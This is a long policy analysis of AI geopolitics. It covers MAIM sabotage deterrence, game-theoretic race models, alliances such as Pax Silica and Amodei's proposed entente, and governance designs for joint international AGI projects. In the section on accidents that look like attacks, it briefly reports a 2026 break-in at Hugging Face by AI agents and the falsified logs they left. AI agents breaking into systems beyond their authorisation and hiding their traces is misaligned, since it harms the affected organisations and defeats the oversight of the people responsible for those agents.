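Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a deeper problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025): a threatened state has little reason to give in, because it would lose its AI programme by doing so but might keep it by ignoring the threat. Abecassis likewise doubts that an attack would harm a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

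For example, suppose success is worth 100 units to a state and sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing it. If the state loses only the project when sabotage works, continuing is worth 20 units on average and stopping is worth zero, so the state continues. To deter the state, sabotage would have to inflict additional damage worth more than 25 units, because 80% of 25 is 20. If sabotage worked only half the time, the additional damage would have to exceed 100 units. An unreliable threat must therefore be much harsher to deter a state, and a harsher attack is more likely to lead to war.

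Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, because escalating interference would make a bid for dominance harder and make other states' objections clear. They also suggest aiming threats at the riskiest methods, especially recursion, and leaving safer research alone. This second answer is better. A state that gave up only recursion would keep its data centres and commercial AI, while one that refused could lose both in an attack. Giving up recursion is then the better choice, provided the state trusts its rivals to leave the rest of its work alone.

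A less convincing claim is that rivals should take it as confirmation of hostile intent when a state fortifies its laboratories and refuses to negotiate. Fear of sabotage would lead a peaceful state to fortify its laboratories too.

### The risk that sabotage starts a war

Mazarr, writing again after the joint article, does not find the basic threat credible and doubts that either country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney also think the target could deter the saboteur. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, though Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky.

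Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called MAIM's threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect opinion to shift as governments grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The law may change more slowly. Mueller notes elsewhere that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. It would be hard to present an unfinished AI project as an imminent attack.

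Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They say it works by disabling a project in advance, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do. The comparison therefore supports the idea that states will attack dangerous projects, but it is poor evidence that the United States and China would attack each other's.

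They also concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Such a state would have few steps short of war to use as warnings.

### How the owner of an AI project can avert an attack

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues takes the perspective of the state that may be attacked. It sorts that state's options into denial, punishment and reassurance, each of which conflicts with some part of MAIM.

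Denial can involve defences, concealment, hardening or spare capacity. The defender must put these in place before an attack and protect many different things, because an attacker can target whatever remains weak. Denial also works poorly when an attacker risks very little, since it may try even if it expects to fail. Mueller also counts disabling the attacker's weapons first as a form of denial, but this could start the war that the defender hoped to avoid.

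Punishment means threatening costly retaliation. Mueller thinks equal damage to the attacker's AI may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice a weaker programme to destroy a stronger one. A larger threat is harder to believe when the original attack was small. Building data centres near civilians could make retaliation more believable, since an attack on them would cause greater outrage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends building them away from civilians to keep sabotage from escalating.

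Reassurance means making peace more attractive to a rival than an attack. A state might share technology, reveal more of its work or even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for the last idea but doubts that it would be easy, because American AI infrastructure is large, highly redundant and privately owned. Vulnerability would also reassure China only if it believed it could do enough damage to punish American misbehaviour.

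A government can combine these approaches, but it cannot make its data centres both as safe and as vulnerable as possible. Mueller recommends starting with measures that have few drawbacks, such as better ways to identify an attacker, and urges a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits. The second recommendation is hard to follow under MAIM. The threat of sabotage is believable largely because governments think superintelligence would bring dominance, so anyone who makes the threat must keep emphasising the danger.

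China may not want to attack at all. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to apply them better. Sabotaging those companies would then harm China's own plans. The leading state, however, has a motive to attack that the MAIM proposal discusses less. Mueller, citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), notes that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep others from getting it. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues have nonetheless argued that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

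### Root's model of the race

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the incentives of the United States and China. His first model is a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

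The following numbers are invented to show the structure. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

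This result supports the claim that states have strong reasons to sabotage each other, but it weakens the case for deterrence. In such a game, restraint does not protect a state, because its rival will attack anyway. MAIM requires a game in which a state attacks only if its rival crosses the threshold.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma normally makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish betrayal in the next round. With the invented numbers above, and permanent sabotage as the punishment, cooperation can last if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. But Root finds that repetition makes competition worse in his model, as do the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and the arrival of "wonder weapons". If such a weapon raised the value of successfully sabotaging a cooperating rival from 4 to 20, cooperation would need nearly a nine-in-ten chance of another round,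 and a winner that became dominant might not face another round.

Root's last extension is more hopeful. It adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, or AI that does not do what its makers intend. Suppose these dangers reduce each side's payoff by 2 units unless both cooperate. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings 2, less than the 3 from cooperation. But if the rival sabotages, sabotage is still better, because it loses 1 unit and cooperation would lose 2. Each side therefore cooperates if it expects the other to, and sabotages if it does not. Dialogue and monitoring matter much more in this version because they can change those expectations.

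The model treats each country as a single player and leaves out allies, other nuclear powers and companies that act on their own. It also assumes that a country gains more from one-sided sabotage than from cooperation. If a government expected sabotage to bring nuclear retaliation, that assumption would be false and the first result would no longer follow.

### When an accident looks like an attack

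Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a state should punish after an attack by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI models made this a practical question. Had those agents entered a Chinese laboratory and damaged a training run, investigators there would have found American software, falsified logs and damage that benefited the United States. Even a truthful denial from the American government would have proved little, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have denied it.

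Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as autonomous agents spread through complex systems. This should make a careful government slower to blame its rival for an incident. If a laboratory suffers three serious accidents and one act of foreign sabotage a year, and the four look alike, each has a 25% chance of being sabotage. With nineteen accidents and still one act of sabotage, the chance falls to 5%. In a crisis, however, officials will reasonably expect more sabotage than usual, and they may have only hours to judge a single event.

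Frequent accidents would also make sabotage easier to hide. A state could disrupt a rival's project and blame a faulty agent, perhaps one of the rival's own. Mueller warns that threats of punishment do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, although attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that sabotage delays a project whether or not the target knows who was responsible. But they also want to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, which depends on the rival knowing who did it and why. A laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will repair the damage and carry on. It may also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate.

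The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up could carry an explanation quickly, but it could not prove that it was true. Even a convincing explanation might not calm a rival. An accidental break-in by today's AI agents would probably do limited harm, and few governments would bomb a data centre over it. With much more capable AI, a government that proved a break-in was accidental would also show that it could not control its own systems, which is a reason for sabotage under MAIM.

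## Alliances and technology blocs

Most states have neither nuclear weapons nor frontier AI. They have no deterrent of their own if a rival makes an AI breakthrough, and little chance of sabotaging the rival's AI work, so many will look to a stronger state for protection. Alliances have long offered such protection, but an AI alliance would differ from ordinary alliances.

An AI alliance must combine its members' armies, as an ordinary alliance does, and also hold a supply chain together. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features. No member could easily replace what another contributes, so Taiwan and the Netherlands have more influence than their armies alone would give them.

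A strong ally can also guarantee a weaker state's security. The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and this is one reason neither has built its own. A similar promise might cover attacks by a rival's AI agents on an ally's power grid. If smaller states believed it, fewer would start frontier AI programmes, and the great powers would have fewer rivals to watch.

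Sharing chips and models could also reassure allies, but the owner can withdraw access overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The order covered citizens of allied as well as rival countries. Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks (Fortune, 2026).

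### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the central problem in his 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. A member of an alliance fears both **abandonment**, in which its ally changes sides or fails to help in a crisis, and **entrapment**, in which its ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Reducing one fear usually increases the other. If a state promises firm support, its ally is less likely to leave but more likely to take risks. If it hedges, it can more easily stay out of its ally's quarrels, but the ally may look for another protector.

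Tight alliances helped spread the war of 1914. Germany gave Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, partly because it had no other dependable ally among the great powers. France stood by Russia for a similar reason. Within about a month of Germany's promise, a quarrel in the Balkans had become a general European war.

Estimates of how often allies abandon one another depend on how researchers count. Alan Ned Sabrosky found in 1980 that states had honoured only about 27% of their alliances in wartime. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell examined what each treaty required and found that allies had kept their promises about 75% of the time. Many apparent betrayals had occurred in wars that the treaty did not cover.

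Entrapment may be rarer than is commonly thought. Michael Beckley examined 188 military disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010 and found only five in which its alliances had arguably drawn it in. However, the five include the Vietnam War, so even rare cases can be very destructive. The United States can also refuse its allies' requests more easily than they can refuse its requests.

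AI could worsen two risks of an alliance: being drawn into a partner's conflict and being abandoned in one's own. If an American company trains its models in the Gulf, a rival that wants to sabotage the project has to attack the host country, which gains chips but does not control the race. Fast cyberattacks would also leave little time for allies to consult. Allies could agree in advance to respond automatically, which would make abandonment less likely, but then one mistaken alert could draw all of them into a conflict.

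### Do defensive pacts deter attacks?

Leeds tested this in a 2003 article, *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, using data on pairs of states from 1816 to 1944. For each year, she asked whether one state had started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. She also separated alliances by what their members had promised, which many earlier studies had not done.

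A defensive pact that protected the potential target lowered the chance of a dispute by a little over a quarter, for example from 1% to roughly 0.7% in a given year. An ally's promise to the potential attacker to join an attack, or merely to stay neutral, raised the chance by about half. A bloc that wants to deter attacks should therefore make clear that it will help a member that is attacked, but not one that attacks.

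In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers disputed the finding that defensive alliances deter conflict. They compared the same states before and after they formed a defensive alliance. New alliances did not generally make disputes less likely, and before the nuclear age, conflict tended to increase after an alliance formed. This fits the older view that an alliance alarms the state it is aimed at, which then arms or finds allies of its own.

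Leeds and Jesse Johnson replied in 2017 that this was the wrong comparison. States often form alliances because danger is already rising, so more disputes afterwards do not show that the alliance caused them. Leeds and Johnson compared states with and without defensive pacts, and again found that those with pacts had fewer disputes, both before and after 1945. Kenwick and Vasquez answered in the same journal that the result was too fragile to rely on.

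Both sides could be drawing on the same facts but making different comparisons. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of being attacked each year. A hostile neighbour starts to arm, which raises the risk to 10%, and the state signs a pact that cuts it to 7%. Compared with the state's original risk, 7% is more than triple, so the pact looks provocative. Compared with the risk to an equally threatened state without a pact, it is 30% lower. Researchers can count disputes, but they have to estimate how threatened each state was before the pact.

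Selection can also make alliances look better at preventing attacks than they are. Great powers may refuse to protect the states most likely to be attacked, in which case their allies would have been safer than average even without a pact. Selection can also make allies look less reliable than they are. Attackers tend to avoid states whose allies they expect to fight, so the alliances tested in war are disproportionately the doubtful ones. Statistical controls cannot fully remove these effects, because governments choose their allies based on fears and private assurances that historians often cannot measure.

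On balance, the evidence suggests that clearly defensive pacts have a modest deterrent effect. It is much less informative about AI alliances, because Leeds's original data end before the nuclear age and a count of disputes would miss a cyber intrusion that stays secret.

### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that democracies form an "entente" to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. They would secure the supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. The lead would give them military superiority. They would also offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported them, until even their adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

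Amodei set out the membership terms more fully in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely with one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, followed by other states willing to meet the coalition's standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The plan includes "mutual defense", which covers sharing intelligence and producing enough drones and cyberdefences for all members. It does not specify whether members would have to go to war for one another.

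The plan's most obvious weakness is China's likely reaction. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic has argued separately that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Chinese officials believe these public claims, they have a motive for a preventive attack.

The offer to share benefits may not be reassuring, because China would have to accept inferiority now in return for generosity later, from a coalition that would by then be strong enough to renege. The plan has no mechanism for solving this commitment problem. A promise to share is more believable while the other side can still respond to a breach.

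Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests. He says nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but he doubts that a small advantage in models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. His objections are mainly to the size of the lead, so most of them would not apply to a coalition that aimed only to avoid falling behind.

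In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly but did not call for a halt. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the three steps he proposes: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually global coordination. Kumari reports that he still wants democracies to stay ahead of China and accepts that their lead limits how far they can slow down alone.

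A 12-month lead would give the democracies 12 months of extra time. If they worked at half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up after two years, during which the democracies would have made one year's normal progress. They could slow down for longer only if China slowed down too. In 2024 the lead was meant to provide military superiority. It is now also meant to allow time for caution, and the plan now eventually needs China's cooperation.

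Neither government has welcomed the idea. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), noted that Amodei was inviting China to negotiate while calling it a "grave danger". This is partly a matter of tone, but a government described as the enemy will reasonably ask what the extra time from a slowdown is for.

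### Pax Silica

The closest existing group to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* counts seven first signatories, and The National reported 24 members by June 2026. India joined in February and the European Union in June. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, takes part but has not signed.

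Members of Pax Silica have accepted very few obligations. The founding declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to be binding, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The signatories say they will reduce risky dependencies, cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the pledge on access as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. But the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models came in the same month the EU signed. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with the coalition's purpose. That may be true, but this assurance gives a foreign hospital or army little reason to depend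 on American models.

The wording has also become less confrontational. The original text, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, used the phrase "coercive dependencies" and referred to networks free from control by countries of concern. The *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website uses "excessive dependencies" instead and does not mention countries of concern. The milder text is probably easier for states that trade heavily with China to sign.

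On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They called the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which contains no promise to defend a member that is attacked. NATO's founding treaty, by contrast, treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Some signatories of the declaration, such as Japan and Australia, already have defence treaties with the United States, but India does not.

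Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In the Philippines, a planned 4,000-acre industrial centre has drawn protests because it could displace farming and fishing communities (*Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing*, 2026).

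Pax Silica could make its members harder to blackmail by finding them other suppliers of minerals and components, but it is a weak deterrent to war. It gives China a reason to feel excluded without giving members any new military protection.

### Middle powers and several centres of decision

Middle powers, meaning states with considerable resources but no place at the AI frontier, want the best models, some say over the rules, and no part in a war between the United States and China. They would struggle to get all three from one patron. The European Commission presented its signing of the Pax Silica declaration as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). But Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Asia Society.

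Britain once lost access to an ally's technology. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue cooperating after the war. But in 1946 Congress banned the sharing of American atomic secrets. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained close cooperation with the United States in 1958, when it had more to offer.

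France went further and built a nuclear force outside American control, because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. In 1974 NATO's members formally recognised that the separate British and French forces strengthened deterrence. An attacker that thought it could scare the United States into staying out would still have to worry about nuclear retaliation from Britain or France.

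Several sovereign AI powers might deter one another in a similar way. Some proposals extend MAIM to middle powers, so that each could detect and disrupt a dangerous project anywhere, including in an allied country. It is unclear whether many states could afford this. Pruet and colleagues list how much computing key AI capabilities need as one of the main unanswered questions. If the amount keeps rising, there may be only two independent powers, even if other states want to be independent too.

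More powers would make a bid for dominance harder to hide, but they would also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of four states has a 50% chance of spotting a real bid, and a 10% chance of wrongly seeing one in a year without any. Suppose also that their judgements are independent and that any state that acts always succeeds.

| Who can order sabotage | Chance of stopping a real bid | Chance of a mistaken attack in a quiet year |
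|---|---|---|
| One state watching alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of the four | 94% | 34% |
| Any two that agree | 69% | 5% |

If any of the four states can act alone, almost no bid succeeds, but a mistaken attack happens about once every three years. Requiring two to agree prevents most mistakes and still stops more bids than a single state could. The improvement is smaller if the states share intelligence, because they will then tend to make the same errors. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one unreliable informant misled more than one Western government about biological weapons. The four would also have to promise not to act alone, and a government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would be strongly tempted to break that promise.

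## The case for joint control, and how it would be organised

A promise not to act alone is weak when every state keeps the means to act alone. Supporters of pooled authority want to remove those means by putting the most dangerous AI under joint control, much as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

A joint project is attractive mainly because it shrinks the prize for winning a race. Suppose two equally capable rivals race to build a superintelligence worth 100 units to whoever gets it first, and each loses 10 units by racing. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so racing is worth 40 units to each on average. A joint project that split the benefits evenly would give each 50. If the rivals are unequal, the shares have to be unequal too. If one state has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 70 units to it and 10 to its rival. The leader would refuse half but might accept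 75, and its rival would still gain from taking 25.

Rivals in a joint project could also slow down without falling behind each other, since a six-month pause would delay both by six months. Amodei's coalition could slow down only until China caught up. The research organisation Forethought thinks even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving itself.

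Participation in a joint project would replace some of the guesswork about a rival's progress. American analysts who now study satellite photographs of Chinese data centres could read the same test results as their Chinese colleagues. They still would not know whether China had a second, secret project, so a joint project also needs a ban on outside work and a way to verify compliance. Sharing also carries a risk, because engineers can take home the methods they learn.

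Pooling could also ease the commitment problem, because a state that never gained a decisive lead alone would not need to promise to use one generously. This works only as long as no member can seize the project.

### Three designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that one international consortium do all advanced AI development, while its members ban such work everywhere else. They argue that testing finished models is not enough, because a model may become dangerous during training. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for safer ways to build them. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Specialised AI, such as software that reads medical scans, would remain legal for everyone.

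Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project run by a smaller coalition. The plan, called "Intelsat for AGI", draws on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence would make China more likely to join. China could buy in later, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

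*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) sets out a design for a treaty body under the United Nations. IAIGO would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate a research programme that included existing laboratories. It would seek to include China from the start, and Christoph suggests that China and the United States might jointly lead its verification work. The organisation would take five to seven years to build, and the ban would not be fully in force until about the fifth year.

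| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | IAIGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | Open to all; the US and China might lead | Nine founders led by the US; others can buy in | Open to all, with leading roles for major AI powers |
| Voting | No stated rule | Votes follow investment, with extra hurdles for major decisions | Weighted votes in three tiers; two-thirds for critical decisions |
| Compute and model weights | One secure site, cut off from the internet | Data centres in founding states; each founder holds part of the encrypted weights | Licensed facilities, open to inspectors |
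| Military use | No stated rule | No detailed rule, but a promise to respect other states' sovereignty | Certified systems could not make lethal decisions on their own |
| Benefits | Equitable shares for all members | Profits mainly in proportion to investment | Technology transfer and aid, especially for poorer states |
| Outsiders | Export controls on AI chips and the means to make them | Benefits if they stop frontier training, exclusion from AI-related trade if they don't | Limits on trade in AI hardware, with possible Security Council action |

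Each design must define the work it forbids or controls elsewhere, and all three do so by the amount of computation used to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Forethought's limit is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Christoph would monitor any training run above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²² operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was far from AGI, used more than three times that amount in 2020.

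Any fixed limit will also become outdated. Hausenloy and colleagues expect better algorithms to deliver the same capability with less computation, so they would lower the limit over time. But a lower limit would cover more projects, including many harmless ones, and smaller projects are easier to hide.

### A vote under the Intelsat-style rules

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that stop training frontier models without permission and do not attack members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

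Suppose members vote on whether to deploy a new model. Assume that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of just under 2% each, and that every share carries a vote.

| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Fails |
| US and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | Fails, 5.3 points short |
| US, five other founders and investors with 6% | 67.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes |
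| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes |
| Everyone except four smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Fails on the founders' count |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails |

No decision could pass without the United States, which could also make any ordinary decision alone. But four small allies with only 7.5% of the votes could stop it from deploying a model. States and investors outside the founding group would be much weaker. Together they would hold 33% of the votes, just short of the third needed to block a decision that all the founders supported.

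The allies' power depends on details that Forethought has not settled. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the founders' count. Under that wording, the four allies would lose if everyone else voted against them.

Non-voting shares cause another difficulty, because control could depend on whether they count towards the total. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Countries that only had good standing would probably not vote either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. If non-voting shares made up at least 22% of the total and were excluded from the count, the United States would have at least two-thirds of the remaining votes by itself (52 ÷ 78), and so complete control. If all 33% of the shares outside the founding group were non-voting but still counted, it would need the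 support of every other founder, which would give each small ally a veto.

### Votes in a global body

Christoph would give each state with advanced AI 100 base votes, plus more for its technological contributions. Second-tier states would get 50, plus more for population, and all others would get 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. If 193 states joined, with five in the top tier and 30 in the second, there would be 6,150 votes before any additions, and the United States would have fewer than 2% of them. Its influence would depend almost entirely on the additional votes, for which Christoph gives no formula.

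No member or coalition could use more than 40% of the voting power. Taken literally, this rule would prevent any coalition from assembling the two-thirds majority that critical decisions require. Christoph presumably means to restrain permanent blocs, but somebody would have to decide when states that vote together count as a bloc. A bloc at the 40% limit could still stop any critical decision, since doing so would take only a little over a third of the votes.

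IAIGO's executive council would have no vetoes. However, the organisation would turn to the UN Security Council for action against a state that defied it, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such action. The states most able to build forbidden AI could therefore block the strongest measures against themselves.

### Who would hold the chips and the weights

MAGIC would work at a single site in a neutral, secure place, possibly Singapore. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and face prison for revealing secrets. They could not join similar AI projects after leaving. One site would be easier to guard and inspect than many, but its host would gain unusual power and an attacker would need to hit only one target. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that concentrating research could slow progress on safety.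 They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure.

Forethought is more concerned that the United States might take over the project after it succeeds. Its proposal would put half the computing power on American territory and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. It would also encrypt and divide the model weights so that unlocking them would take at least six founders.

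Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing to do this. In the simplest case, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point, but any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret. A more complicated curve can raise the number of holders needed from two to six.

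This method would protect stored weights but not weights in use. The project would have to unlock a model to run it, and whoever controlled the data centre at that moment might be able to copy the weights. Hardware that required several states' approval for each use could reduce the danger if engineers could make it secure.

Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches in its data centres. Its softer alternative would give each founder a share of the project's chips and the power to destroy only that share. An ally could then shrink the project in protest, but might not be able to stop it.

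### What armed forces could do with it

The designs give the least detail on military use, although it matters most for preventing war. Hausenloy and colleagues give no rule for it. Forethought's project would aim to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI and would promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. It would also bar models from being loyal to any one country or person. But the plan does not state whether American forces could use the project's models to plan operations or design weapons. Four smaller founders could refuse to deploy a model for such purposes, but once it was in general use, they would have much less control over what an army did with it.

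Christoph proposes more specifically that major powers receive exclusive access to certified AGI, with built-in safeguards to uphold the laws of war and prevent it from making lethal decisions on its own. These safeguards would be valuable, but they would not protect the military balance. An AI could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent by tracking its submarines or breaking into its command network, even if humans made every decision to kill.

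Under all three designs, states would keep their own armies and nuclear weapons. They would share the development of advanced AI much more fully than its use, so a member might still worry that its partners could do more with the same model. A state with more drones, satellites and missiles would probably gain more from an AI that could coordinate them.

### What members and outsiders would receive

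MAGIC's first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, which members could share at almost no extra cost. If it later built safe general-purpose AI, members would also have to divide the profits from automating much of the economy. Hausenloy and colleagues want an equitable division but do not specify each member's share. They would let many states join the ban and receive its benefits, but admit far fewer people to the most sensitive research.

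Forethought's plan offers outsiders more than a normal alliance would. Countries in good standing would get part of the profits, trade in AI products, and cheap but restricted access to the project's models. They would share 10% of the equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. China would receive about 1% in total, almost all of it because of its population. In return, it would have to stop training frontier models unless the project gave permission.

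China could get a larger share by investing. But even if it bought the entire 23% on offer, it could not block a major decision that all the founders supported. It also would not have a kill switch, hold part of the encrypted weights or be counted among the founders. Chinese leaders would be paying for a project led by their main rival, with no power to stop that rival from using it against them.

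### When a joint project is one side of a race

Intelsat for AGI would pool authority within a bloc. Its nine founders are unlikely to fight one another, and only the United States has several companies at the AI frontier. These allies are barely racing each other, so uniting them in one project would do little to reduce competition between them, and the race with China would continue.

It could also make that race more dangerous. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The coalition would then be far enough ahead to slow down at crucial moments. Beijing would see the same plan as a better-funded American effort to win, backed by a threat to cut China out of AI-related trade. Forethought's promises to outsiders raise the same commitment problem as Amodei's entente.

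Forethought acknowledges that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It still prefers the coalition, because a small group can reach agreement faster, make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and avoid deadlock in the Security Council. It also thinks coalitions of democracies are less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member will demand protection from the others. Forethought admits that the 52% American share underrepresents most of the world's people, but assumes the project needs the United States and that Washington would not accept less.

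The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. If these benefits did not persuade it to accept joint control, its partners could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to supply China instead. Forethought concedes that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that superintelligence is close.

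The plan compares better with a purely American project than with a universal one. A Chinese government might prefer American AI to be subject to a veto by Germany, Japan and two other allies rather than controlled by Washington alone. The gain would be real but modest, because China could not count on those allies to protect it.

Forethought's support is tentative. It worries about slow decisions, concentrated power and the novelty of the arrangement, and says it does not plan to pursue this line of research further. In a footnote to the newsletter version, the author is more hesitant than when first writing the plan, because AI that speeds up its own research may bring less dramatic progress than expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. Either would make an emergency monopoly less necessary.

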